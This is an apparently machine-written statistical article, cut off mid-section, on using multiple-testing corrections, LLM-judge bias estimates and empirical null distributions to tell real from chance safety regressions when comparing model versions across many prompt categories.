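# Empirical null calibration for safety evaluation differences across many prompt categories and model versions

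## Comparing two model versions over hundreds of prompt categories

Empirical null calibration is a statistical method for picking out real changes from many measured differences. Any such method needs a null distribution, which describes how the measurements vary when nothing has changed. Textbook tests take this distribution from theory, while empirical null calibration estimates it from data, using either the bulk of the measurements or control comparisons in which nothing can have changed. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, developed much of the method for genetics, where one experiment yields thousands of comparisons.

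Developers of large language models face the same kind of problem. Before a release, a developer runs the new model and an older baseline model on the same set of risky prompts. The prompts fall into N categories, each of which tests one kind of risk, such as help with fraud or encouragement of self-harm. A judge, usually another language model, labels every response safe or unsafe. The developer then has two unsafe-response rates per category and has to decide which categories got worse. A person can read the transcripts behind every difference when there are five categories, but with three hundred, the developer needs a rule for choosing which categories to examine, and the rule has to account for differences due to chance.

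### From labels to a z-score

Category i contains n_i prompts. Its difference, d_i, is the new model's unsafe-response rate minus the baseline's, so a positive value means that the new model did worse. A difference of five percentage points is strong evidence in a category of 5,000 prompts and close to none in a category of 20. To put categories of different sizes on one scale, the analyst divides each difference by its standard error s_i, the typical size of chance error in d_i:

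z_i = d_i / s_i

Much of the current advice on computing s_i comes from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Chance error then includes variation in which questions were drawn as well as randomness in the model's answers. This assumption suits safety categories, because a set of 200 fraud prompts matters only as a sample of what users might type.

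The simplest standard error is the unpaired one, which treats the two models' results as separate samples. If r is the new model's unsafe rate and b the baseline's, then

s = √( r(1 − r)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

Suppose a category has 200 prompts. The baseline gives 12 unsafe responses (6%) and the new model gives 22 (11%). The difference is 0.05, the unpaired standard error is 0.028, and z is 1.80.

But both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for any model to handle safely. That shared difficulty raises or lowers both rates together and mostly cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired standard error. For each prompt j, let D_j be +1 if only the new model was unsafe, −1 if only the baseline was, and 0 if the two models got the same label. The average of the D_j is d, and

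s = √( Σ (D_j − d)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose that, in the example, 8 prompts drew unsafe responses from both models, 14 from only the new model and 4 from only the baseline. The standard error then falls to 0.021 and z rises to 2.38.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions an evaluation needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared sample-size formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. At the median, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the same gap.

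Pairing does nothing about a different problem, which is that prompts often come in families. A red-teamer writes one scenario and then rewords it four ways, or translates it into six languages. If the model fails on one version it will probably fail on the others, so four versions carry less information than four unrelated prompts. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

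s = (1/n) √( Σ over families ( Σ within family (D_j − d) )² )

Suppose the 200 prompts are 50 scenarios, each worded four ways. Five scenarios have two new failures each and four have one each, for a total of 14. The 4 failures that disappeared come from two other scenarios. The clustered standard error is 0.027, which lowers z back to 1.83 and removes nearly all of the gain from pairing.

That example is not extreme. Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, a reading-comprehension test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions in ten languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Kotawala found that clustering can also change conclusions. Of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark,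 four were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably when Kotawala treated questions as independent, and six were too small after clustering by subject.

An analyst can also shrink the standard error by averaging several responses per prompt. This reduces the variance from randomness in the responses, but not the variance from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples could cut it by more than two thirds.

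### P-values and McNemar's test

The standard way to turn a z-score into a decision starts from the null hypothesis that the true difference in the category is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Computing it requires a null distribution, which is the distribution of z-scores in unchanged categories. The usual choice is the theoretical null, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction then has a two-sided p-value below 0.05. In the example, the unpaired, paired and clustered z-scores have p-values of 0.072, 0.017 and 0.068, so only the paired formula gives a significant difference at the conventional 5% level, even though all three use the same 400 labels.

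An older and more direct test exists for safe-or-unsafe labels. Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that when two proportions come from the same subjects, only the subjects whose results differ help show which proportion is higher. In the example, both models got the same label on 182 of the 200 prompts, so the test uses only the other 18. If neither model is less safe, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is 0.015, or 0.031 counting equally lopsided results in the other direction. The test doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which helps in small categories. It is still invalid for families of reworded prompts, because their results are not independent.

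Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, built a procedure on the one-sided version of this test to detect when a model has become less accurate, rather than less safe. Engineers can use it to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing numbers with fewer bits, has made it worse. The test is sensitive to small losses because it compares answers one by one. On a suite of 25,282 questions, one compressed variant of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, with a pooled p-value of 0.000017.

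Their controls matter as much for safety testing. They ran the original model again with the same command, then with different serving software, on a single processor, and on different hardware. In theory, none of this should affect the answers. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped anyway, because rounding errors accumulate differently from run to run. The flips went in both directions about equally, and the test flagged none of the four reruns. Counting flips alone would have been misleading, because two compressed variants had nearly the same flip rate (8.7% and 9.0%), but only the second had measurably lost accuracy.

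Kübler and colleagues also offer three ways to combine several benchmarks into one verdict. The pooled test puts all questions into one table. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest standardised drop and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce a drop that large somewhere in the suite. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks. The choice of test can change the conclusion, as it did for one variant with 8-bit weights. That variant lost only 0.11 points overall, with a pooled p-value of 0.21, but its max-drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.013. This pattern fits a loss confined to part of the suite, which a total would hide, but it may also be chance. Kübler and colleagues compared seventeen variants with their baselines. If none had got worse and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of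 at least one p-value that small.

All three methods test whether anything got worse. A developer with 300 safety categories wants to know which ones got worse, which requires a separate decision for each category.

### Three hundred tests at once

Suppose that a new model is exactly as safe as the baseline in all 300 categories and that the theoretical null holds. A two-sided test at the 5% level will flag about 15 categories on average, roughly half as regressions and half as improvements. If the categories are independent, the chance of no flags is about two in ten million. A developer should therefore expect a release report to list about seven "statistically significant regressions" for a new model even if its safety has not changed.

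Statisticians have three standard corrections. They differ in what they protect against.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With N = 300 and a level α of 0.05, a category counts as changed only if its p-value is at most 0.05/300, or 0.000167. Under the theoretical null, this requires a z-score of about 3.8. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag, to at most 5%.

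Holm's procedure gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and never flags fewer categories. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), the third with α/(N − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and only the categories before that point count as changed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. The analyst picks a tolerable share q, sorts the p-values in the same way, and gives the p-value of rank i the threshold i × q/N. The procedure then finds the last category in this order whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That category and every one before it count as changed, including any earlier ones that missed their own thresholds.

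Invented results for 300 categories show the difference. Both α and q are 0.05, and every p-value after the eighth exceeds all of its thresholds.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.000167 | 0.000167 | 0.000167 |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.000167 | 0.000167 | 0.000333 |
| 3 | 0.00030 | 0.000167 | 0.000168 | 0.000500 |
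| 4 | 0.00051 | 0.000167 | 0.000168 | 0.000667 |
| 5 | 0.00080 | 0.000167 | 0.000169 | 0.000833 |
| 6 | 0.00105 | 0.000167 | 0.000169 | 0.001000 |
| 7 | 0.00110 | 0.000167 | 0.000170 | 0.001167 |
| 8 | 0.00450 | 0.000167 | 0.000171 | 0.001333 |

Bonferroni and Holm both flag two categories. When N is large, Holm's thresholds rise so slowly that it rarely flags many more categories than Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg flags seven. The sixth-smallest p-value is above its threshold, but its category is still flagged because the seventh is below its own threshold.

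The gap is similar in real data. In *False Discovery Rate Control*, a book chapter, Efron applies the procedure to 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study. At the 0.1 level, Benjamini–Hochberg picks out 28 genes, while a close relative of Holm's procedure, which uses the same thresholds but works from the largest p-value down, picks out 9. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a developer deciding which transcripts to read, since a false flag wastes an afternoon but a missed regression may reach users. A developer who blocks a release whenever any category is flagged has more reason to use Holm's procedure.

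Corrections of this kind have started to appear in work on language model evaluation, though mostly for comparisons between models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper describing a software library, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. By the unpaired formula, those three gaps have z-scores of about 2.2 to 2.4, so each would have been significant as a single test. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies and could not pair the models' answers. A paired analysis might well have found some of the three gaps significant.

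The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, in its basic form, assumes that the p-values of the unchanged categories are independent. Efron considers this limitation mostly unimportant in practice, but in the same discussion calls the choice of null distribution "crucial". All three corrections take the p-values as given, and these will be too small if the z-scores of unchanged categories are more spread out than the theoretical null allows. There are several reasons to expect this in safety evaluations. Evaluators can detect the problem when they have hundreds of z-scores, most of them probably from unchanged categories, but not when they have only a single test.

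### What developers publish

System cards, the safety reports that developers release with their models, contain tables suited to this kind of analysis but rarely include the analysis itself. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the new model gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of them, compared with 97.09% (± 0.20%) for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Separate tables cover areas such as child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity, nearly all with a ± figure.

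The card's chapter on these evaluations does not define the ±, but it looks like a 95% margin, or about two standard errors. In one table, the new model scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on 300 harmful election prompts, which is one failure. The standard error of that rate is 0.33 points, half the reported ±.

The guess matters for disordered eating, where the unsafe rate went from 2.12% (± 0.66%) for Mythos 5 to 4.31% (± 0.96%) for the new model, and Anthropic describes the two as performing comparably. If those are 95% margins, the unpaired z-score is about 3.7, and the difference is significant even after a Bonferroni correction over 16 areas. If each ± is a single standard error, z is 1.9, and the difference is not significant even without a correction. "Comparable" may still be a fair description of a two-point rise under grading that Anthropic calls deliberately conservative. Readers cannot tell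 from the card whether Anthropic judged the rise to be noise or a small real difference.

Other rows were too imprecise to show much in either direction. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the appropriate-response rate was 60% (± 14%) for the new model and 54% (± 14%) for Mythos 5. On the same reading of the ±, and without pairing, the difference would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant. Anthropic does not mention correcting any of these comparisons for the number of areas.

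OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares safety scores by category with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Older cards, such as OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, have a similar layout. The Astra card includes 95% confidence intervals for a table of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. For the tests with image inputs, OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved and that a regression in the hate category "is not statistically significant", but it doesn't name a test or give a p-value in the accompanying text. A non-significant regression in a small category is weak evidence that nothing got worse, because a test with few prompts misses most real changes.

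Deciding what to do with evaluation results is largely a matter of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, describes borderline decisions about dangerous capabilities as "a function of vibes", but acknowledges that most of them come out well.

Judgement may be enough with 16 areas, but some benchmarks divide risk more finely. AIR-Bench 2024, a public benchmark, draws its 314 risk categories from government regulations and company policies. It has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, so one changed label moves a category's unsafe rate by more than five points. If both models are unsafe about 10% of the time, the unpaired standard error in a category of 18 is about 10 points. A regression would then have to reach roughly 20 points to be significant in a single test and nearly 40 after Bonferroni correction. Few real regressions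 are that large. A developer using a benchmark like this therefore has to analyse the categories jointly, and the results then depend heavily on the assumed null distribution.

No public safety evaluation appears to have estimated an empirical null distribution from its own category differences. The method and nearly all the experience of using it come from genetics and neighbouring fields.

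## Why evaluation differences do not follow the standard normal null

The theoretical null is correct only if the expected difference in an unchanged category is zero and s_i matches the actual size of the chance error in d_i. Both conditions can fail even when two models differ only by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models whose training differed in the random seed. The pairs produced more significant differences than the theoretical null predicts on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and fewer on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

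### Wider, shifted and narrower nulls

Errors that vary from category to category widen the null. To see by how much, write the difference in an unchanged category as the sum of two parts:

d_i = e_i + u_i

Here e_i is the sampling error that s_i measures, with variance s_i². The other part, u_i, is an error that affects the whole category, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ across categories. Suppose the new model has a habit of restating the user's request before refusing it, and the judge sometimes mistakes this for compliance. If the habit is common with fraud prompts and rare with medical ones, u_i is positive for fraud and close to zero for medicine. When the two parts are independent their variances add, and dividing by s_i² gives

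Var(z_i) = (s_i² + τ²) / s_i² = 1 + τ²/s_i²

Adding prompts to a category shrinks s_i but does not change τ, so the standard normal null fits worse as the evaluation grows. The table shows this for 300 unchanged categories, with τ equal to 2 percentage points and s equal to 2 points at 200 prompts. If τ were zero, the last two columns would be 15 and 0.05 in every row.

| Prompts per category | s (points) | Standard deviation of z | Expected false flags at the 5% level | Expected false flags after Bonferroni |
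|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1.12 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.41 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 800 | 1 | 2.24 | 114 | 28 |
| 3,200 | 0.5 | 4.12 | 190 | 108 |

In a benchmark like AIR-Bench, with about 18 prompts per category and standard errors near 10 points, the same τ would raise the standard deviation only to 1.02, which is too small a change to notice.

An error common to all categories shifts the null distribution away from zero. If the judge overstates the new model's unsafe response rate by one percentage point in every category, and the standard error s is 2 points, every z-score rises by 0.5. A two-sided 5% test on 300 unchanged categories will then flag about 22 regressions and 2 improvements, rather than 7 or 8 of each. A real fall in safety across all categories would produce the same kind of shift.

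Overestimated standard errors make the null too narrow. The usual cause is an unpaired formula applied to models that answered the same prompts. In the earlier example of 200 prompts, the unpaired standard error was 0.028 and the paired one 0.021, so z-scores based on the unpaired formula would have a standard deviation of about 0.75. A 5% test would flag about 3 of 300 unchanged categories instead of 15, but it would also miss real regressions that a correct test would catch.

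These faults can offset one another. With an unpaired s of 2.8 points, a true sampling error of 2.1 and a τ of 1.8, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 0.99. The histogram looks fine, and the test flags about 14 of 300 unchanged categories. Switching to the correct paired formula raises that number to about 41.

### Sampled answers and the choice of prompts

Wang separates prediction noise, the randomness in a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For models A and B answering a random question x, the two add up to the total:

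Var(A − B) = Var over x of the expected gap + average over x of the variance at fixed x

When the same questions are hard for both models, pairing their results by question cancels most of the data noise, which is the variation due to the choice of questions. Prediction noise remains because each model draws its answer independently, and the two variances add at any fixed question.

For this reason, paired prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Wang measured both over more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a competition mathematics benchmark, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large for two training runs from the same checkpoint on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can change which noise is larger.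 On CRUXEval, another coding test, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. These benchmarks all score correctness. Safety evaluations may differ, since a model that always refuses a given prompt contributes no prediction noise on that prompt.

Data noise and prediction noise don't distort the null as long as s_i includes both, as it does in the paired formula, even with one response per prompt. If a developer instead reruns the same prompts and calculates s_i only from the spread between runs, s_i leaves out data noise, and the variance of z becomes 1 plus the ratio of data variance to prediction variance. At the upper end of the MATH500 range, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.12. Unlike the misfit from τ, this excess variance doesn't grow with the number of prompts, because data variance and prediction variance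 shrink at the same rate.

Benchmarks commonly publish intervals that reflect only reruns of a fixed set of tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several examples and notes that OpenAI has itself warned of "overly tight confidence intervals" from resampling attempts at each problem.

For controlled experiments, Wang recommends averaging several answers per prompt. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, adding averaging to pairing cut the standard error of a typical difference from 4 points to between 1 and 2. But anything that shrinks s_i also raises τ²/s_i². With a τ of 1 point, the variance of z would rise from 1.06 to between 1.25 and 2. Averaging therefore adds power to detect errors as well as real differences.

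Safety prompts are also rarely a random sample, which the usual standard error requires. A small team with its own habits of phrasing writes them, often using the same system prompt or template for all of them. Testing both models on the same prompts cancels the effects of this wording that the models share, but not the effects specific to one model.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, some models do better with one harness (the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools) than with another. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses and estimated that this model-by-harness effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the effects are independent between models, they add an error with a standard deviation of about 5 points to a comparison of two models under one harness, and more tasks would not reduce it. The leaderboard's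 published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's intervals, which include the harness effect, separate none.

Related prompts also make z depart from the standard normal, but in a way that is easier to predict. If the analyst ignores prompt families, the standard deviation of z equals the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one, which was as high as 3.05 in Miller's benchmarks. Pairing results by prompt doesn't remove this effect. The ratio stays roughly constant as new scenarios are added, but it grows with more rewordings of existing ones.

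### When a judge's errors cancel

It would be convenient if a strict judge were equally strict with both models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact condition. Let p be a model's true unsafe rate, α the share of its safe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and β the share of its unsafe responses that the judge labels safe. The judge's signed bias for that model is

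b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the measured difference between two models is wrong by b_new − b_baseline. The judge's offset therefore cancels only if it is the same for both models. In an unchanged category, this happens whenever α and β are the same for both. A judge with equal error rates also shrinks real differences, by a factor of 1 − α − β, but it doesn't create a difference where none exists.

A new model often writes in a different style from the old one, which can change α, the rate at which the judge marks safe responses as unsafe. Suppose both models are unsafe 5% of the time, but the new one explains its refusals in more detail. The judge sometimes mistakes this detail for harmful help, so α rises from 2% to 4%. The measured unsafe rate then rises by 1.9 points although safety has not changed.

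False positives matter most when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on clinical records with deliberately inserted faults. If 1% of cases contained a real fault, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% did. In a category with a 1% failure rate, most cases flagged as unsafe could therefore be false positives, and a small change in the false positive rate could look like a large change in safety.

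Crayton also measured the problem, in a study of how often models make claims about invented films, cities and scientists when users press them. The automatic scorer had a good overall F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt condition to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised false claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by a non-significant 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The reference labels came from another language model, and the samples were too small for the variation in false-positive rates to be statistically significant. The study compared prompts rather than model versions, but the same algebra applies to both.

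Unequal offsets can shift the null or widen it, depending on how much they vary by category, and judges' reliability varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six judges assess responses to prompts from AIR-Bench. Some prompts concerned violence, crime or self-harm, while others asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers translated each response into five languages and measured how consistently each judge reached the same safety verdict, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the violent and criminal prompts, but only from 0.09 to 0.58 for the others, leaving out one judge that gave the same verdict every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 called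 most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. All the responses came from one model, so the study can't show how much of this would cancel between two models, but it does make a single offset for all categories implausible.

Offsets also depend on which model the judge is scoring. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the same conversational questions and scored each other's answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Gemini 3 Flash 2.7 points above Qwen 2.5 7B, while Qwen gave the two identical scores. Two versions from one developer resemble each other far more than Gemini and Qwen do, so their offsets are probably much closer. But even a small difference between offsets matters in a category where s_i is one percentage point.

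### Rerunning a judge and replacing it

A developer who distrusts a judge can rerun it or try a different one, and the two checks measure different things. Ayyagari (2026) did both in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Four judges compared a fixed set of answers from ten models with a baseline's answers, ten times each. The judges' versions were fixed and their temperature was zero, which many evaluators expect to make verdicts repeatable.

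Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from one run to another, depending on the judge and benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% changed on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts. These changes came from only 12.5% of the comparisons, presumably mostly close calls. The overall results were much steadier, and no model's win or loss against the baseline reversed.

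Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, such as a newer version over an older one. Twelve of these orderings held in all ten runs of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

Rerunning a judge redraws the random part of its verdicts, which is roughly independent from prompt to prompt and so averages out. The clinical study found that repeated judgments disagreed 6.6% of the time. At that rate, the judge's randomness adds an error of about 1.8 points to the difference between two models over 200 prompts, and 0.18 points over 20,000. The paired standard error already includes this error because it is computed from the judge's labels. Replacing the judge changes the systematic part of the verdicts, which depends on what the judge counts as unsafe and which styles mislead it. That part is the same in every run and doesn't shrink with more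 prompts, so a judge can give nearly identical verdicts in every run and still have a large bias.

Rewording the judge's instructions falls between the two. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one judge model three versions of the same rubric. Chance-corrected agreement between the versions averaged 0.747, where 1 is perfect, and varied with the type of response.

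Messing measured how much the choice of judge and the wording of the judging prompt affect scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories. Three judges labeled each of 141 responses from four models under several versions of the judging prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the prompt's wording affected each judge added 12.4%. Differences between items within a category, which a conventional standard error does capture, made up 20.8%.

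Standard errors that ignore the judge are much too small. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, they were 53% to 70% below the corrected values, which were roughly two to three times as large. A related test used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. The target was an average over all judges and prompts. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion, and the same mechanism makes τ²/s_i² grow.

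These figures describe scores, not paired differences. If a judge is equally strict with two models, its average strictness cancels out of the difference, and so does much of the 43.8%. The judge's bias toward one model or the other remains, and Messing's analysis doesn't separate it out. The results therefore can't serve as an estimate of τ in the formula, though they do show that judges are a large source of error in safety scores.

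### Serving conditions

When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, rounding errors flipped a few percent of the scores. These flips don't cancel when two models are compared, because each model has its own. But they are nearly independent across prompts, so s_i includes them too. Ayyagari suspects that similar causes, including the way servers batch requests from different users, make the judges' verdicts unstable, but did not isolate any.

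Systematic differences in how the two models run are more damaging. Ayyagari's experiment limited answers to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which cut off some of the longer ones, and the judges may have differed in how they scored the incomplete answers. If a new model writes longer answers than the old one, applying the same limit to both will cut off more of the new model's answers, mainly in categories that call for long ones. This creates another category-level error even though both models have identical settings.

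### Efron's four reasons

The closest parallel to safety testing comes from education. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, analysed test results from 3,748 California high schools. Each school's z-score compared the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students, after subtracting the typical gap. Its denominator was the unpaired standard error for two proportions, which a safety evaluator might also use. The central part of the histogram had a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with 1 under the standard normal null, so the gaps varied between schools by about 1.1 standard errors (√(1.52² − 1)) beyond what sampling explains. The theoretical null flagged eight times as many schools as the empirical null, a result Efron called "completely untrustworthy".

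Efron gives four reasons why a theoretical null can fail, and all of them have counterparts in safety evaluation. The most familiar is that its mathematical assumptions don't hold. For example, the theoretical null may require normal data, but a category with two failures in 50 prompts yields a z-score whose distribution is far from normal.

Unobserved covariates, or influences that nobody recorded, can also widen the null. In a study of breast cancer patients, age or general health might affect some genes more than others. In a safety evaluation, response length, tone and refusal style can affect the judge more in some categories than in others. Unobserved covariates probably account for much of τ.

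The third reason is that the observations in a single test can be correlated. The breast cancer study compared seven patients who had one gene mutation with eight who had another, and measurements were strongly correlated within two groups of four patients. Each test therefore had less information than its formula assumed. Families of reworded prompts reduce the information in a category's test in the same way.

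The last reason is correlation between the tests, such as between categories that share a cause of failure. Correlation can make the distribution of the z-scores as a group wider or narrower than the theoretical null, even if each z-score alone follows the null exactly.

Permutation tests replace the textbook null distribution with one made from the data. To compare two models, the analyst would randomly swap their labels on each prompt, recompute z, and repeat many times. This handles failed mathematical assumptions, but it can't detect unobserved covariates, because swapping removes any systematic difference between the models' responses, including the difference in style that misled the judge. In the breast cancer data, the permutation null was almost exactly standard normal, though the histogram of the actual z-values was much wider.

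The choice of null changed the conclusions. At a false discovery rate of 0.10, Benjamini–Hochberg found 107 genes in the breast cancer data with the theoretical null and none with an empirical null. In a study of HIV patients, where the histogram was narrower than the theoretical null, switching to an empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180.

### False discovery guarantees depend on the null

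Newer procedures offer stronger guarantees than Benjamini–Hochberg, but they also need a correct null. One example is DISCO, a Google DeepMind method that Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed for automated searches in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. In these searches, an AI agent proposes patterns in another model's behaviour, for instance that more than 20% of its summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words, and then tests them with new queries. Existing methods that rely on a language model's own judgement of its findings reported patterns that were false between 40% and 95% of the time.

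DISCO measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the winnings from a bet against the null with a stake of $1, so a large value is evidence that the null is false. Bets can follow one another, and the agent can multiply the e-values from successive batches of queries. To choose which patterns to report, the e-BH procedure sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank k for which

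k × E_(k) / K ≥ 1/α

where E_(k) is the k-th largest e-value and α is the tolerable false discovery rate. It reports the top k patterns. With 300 hypotheses and α at 0.10, reporting ten patterns requires the tenth e-value to be at least 300. The guarantee holds however the hypotheses are correlated, which is a real advantage over the basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Adding e-BH to the existing methods lowered their false discovery rates to about the 10% target, but it also reduced their true discoveries by 36% on average. DISCO recovers some of the lost power by letting the agent decide during the search how many hypotheses to test.

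Madras and colleagues convert p-values to e-values with the formula E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. They state that the p-values must be valid, with a known null distribution. Suppose κ is 0.5 and a test gives a z-score of 3. Under the theoretical null, the two-sided p-value is 0.0027 and the e-value is 9.6. If the null actually has a standard deviation of 1.41, the correct p-value is 0.034 and the e-value should be 2.7. The expected e-value under that null would be infinite instead of at most 1.

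Multiplying across batches makes this worse, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of response will misread it in every batch, so the product can keep growing even if the behaviour doesn't exist. DISCO's hypotheses are about a single model rather than a difference between two, but a procedure for comparing versions would have the same weakness if it used the usual z-scores.

### Repairing the standard errors

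When the source of error is known, fixing the z-scores is better than estimating a new null. This means removing the bias from d_i and adding the missing variance to s_i, using methods such as pairing, clustering by prompt family and sampling the prompts properly. These fixes can differ from category to category, whereas an empirical null usually applies one correction to all of them.

Judge bias is harder to repair. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on responses with trusted labels and then correcting the score. In the notation used above, if the judge reports an unsafe rate of r, the corrected rate is

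p = (r − α) / (1 − α − β)

The confidence interval also has to reflect the judge's error rates, α and β. If these rates differ between the two models, using the same values for both would leave the bias in place, so a comparison needs separate estimates for each model.

Crayton tried this with 48 audited responses per condition. The correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while direct rating by the reference model gave 7.0. But the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point gap between false-positive rates of about 20% and 30% requires 292 truly negative responses on each side. For two models and 300 categories, that comes to about 175,000 trusted labels.

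Using several judges is cheaper. Messing suggests a small pilot study that varies the judges and their prompts to find the sources of variance before paying for the full evaluation. For AILuminate, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra cost by rotating judges, so that each one scores an equal share of the answers and their average offsets cancel. With five judge calls per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. When comparing two versions, both models' responses to a prompt should go to the same judge, or the rotation will add back some of the noise that pairing removed.

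Rotation doesn't remove errors that the judges share, and they seem to share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar tasks, with 100 human labels per item. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Safety judgments may be less correlated than this, but the judges come from the same developers and learned from similar data.

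The repairs also cover only the sources of error that someone has modelled. Messing's framework has no term for a judge that favours one tested model over another. Rotation cancels each judge's average offset but leaves any offset that varies by scenario in the residual, and in safety testing τ comes from the variation by category. A developer who has made every feasible repair can still check the spread of the resulting z-scores. If most categories are probably unchanged and the central standard deviation is still 1.4, either s_i omits some source of error or many categories have changed slightly.

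## The two-groups model and the probability that a change is real

A histogram that is too wide shows that the theoretical null is wrong, but the developer still has to decide which of 300 categories changed. The two-groups model treats the z-scores as a mixture of two populations, one from unchanged categories and one from changed categories. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a category with a particular z-score has not changed.

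### Bayes' rule for a z-score

In the model, each category is null with probability p0 or non-null with probability p1 = 1 − p0. The z-scores of null categories have a density f0(z), which is a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that a z-score falls there. Non-null categories have a different density, f1(z), with more of its area far from zero. The analyst sees only the combined z-scores, whose density is

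f(z) = p0·f0(z) + p1·f1(z)

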